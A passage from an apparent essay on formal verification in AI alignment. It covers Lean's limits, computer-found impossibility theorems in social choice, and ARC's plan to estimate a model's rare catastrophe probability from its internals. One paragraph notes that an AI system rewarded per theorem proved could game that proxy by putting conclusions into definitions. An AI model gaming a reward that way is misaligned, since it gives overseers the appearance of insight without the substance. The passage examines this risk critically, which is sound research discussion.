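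Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is informative. Ge and colleagues gave weights that reversed the crucial pair of responses in their own example, a step Lean would have rejected. But Lean would have accepted Turner's 2019 theorem because it was valid, even though it was a tautology. Shah and Kosoy found that problem by asking what the result meant.

Proofs that take little effort help most with the first of the four questions. We can have a machine try to prove or refute a claim, then try again with each assumption removed in turn. If the proof still works without an assumption, the claim didn't need it. The machine can also look for a contradiction among the assumptions, or for the simplest object that meets a definition, which may well be something trivial like a rock or a doorstop. It would become reasonable to try every combination of changes to the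 off-switch game. But if the machine finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, we still don't know whether the claim is true.

Social choice theorists did something similar long before language models. In 2009 Tobias Nipkow published computer-checked versions of two of Geanakoplos's proofs of Arrow's theorem. In 2011 Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss studied how to extend someone's ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets of objects. They collected 20 principles from the literature and had a computer search about a million combinations of them for conflicts. The search found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new. People had already proposed all 20 principles for other reasons, so the computer could not choose definitions that made the results trivial.

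That safeguard would disappear if developers rewarded an AI system for each alignment theorem it proved. The number of theorems is a proxy for insight, and the easiest way to raise it is to put the conclusions into the definitions.

Some current work in alignment starts by choosing a precise statement that could turn out to be false. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. A thousand tests will almost certainly miss something that happens once in a million runs, so ARC hopes to calculate the estimate from the model's internal structure instead, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

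ARC's plan relies on a conjecture called the Matching Sampling Principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any kind of network, such a calculation can be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. An AI system could try to prove or refute this, and the answer would affect whether the plan is worth pursuing. But ARC also needs a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are, and people will have to judge whether its scores match what they care about.
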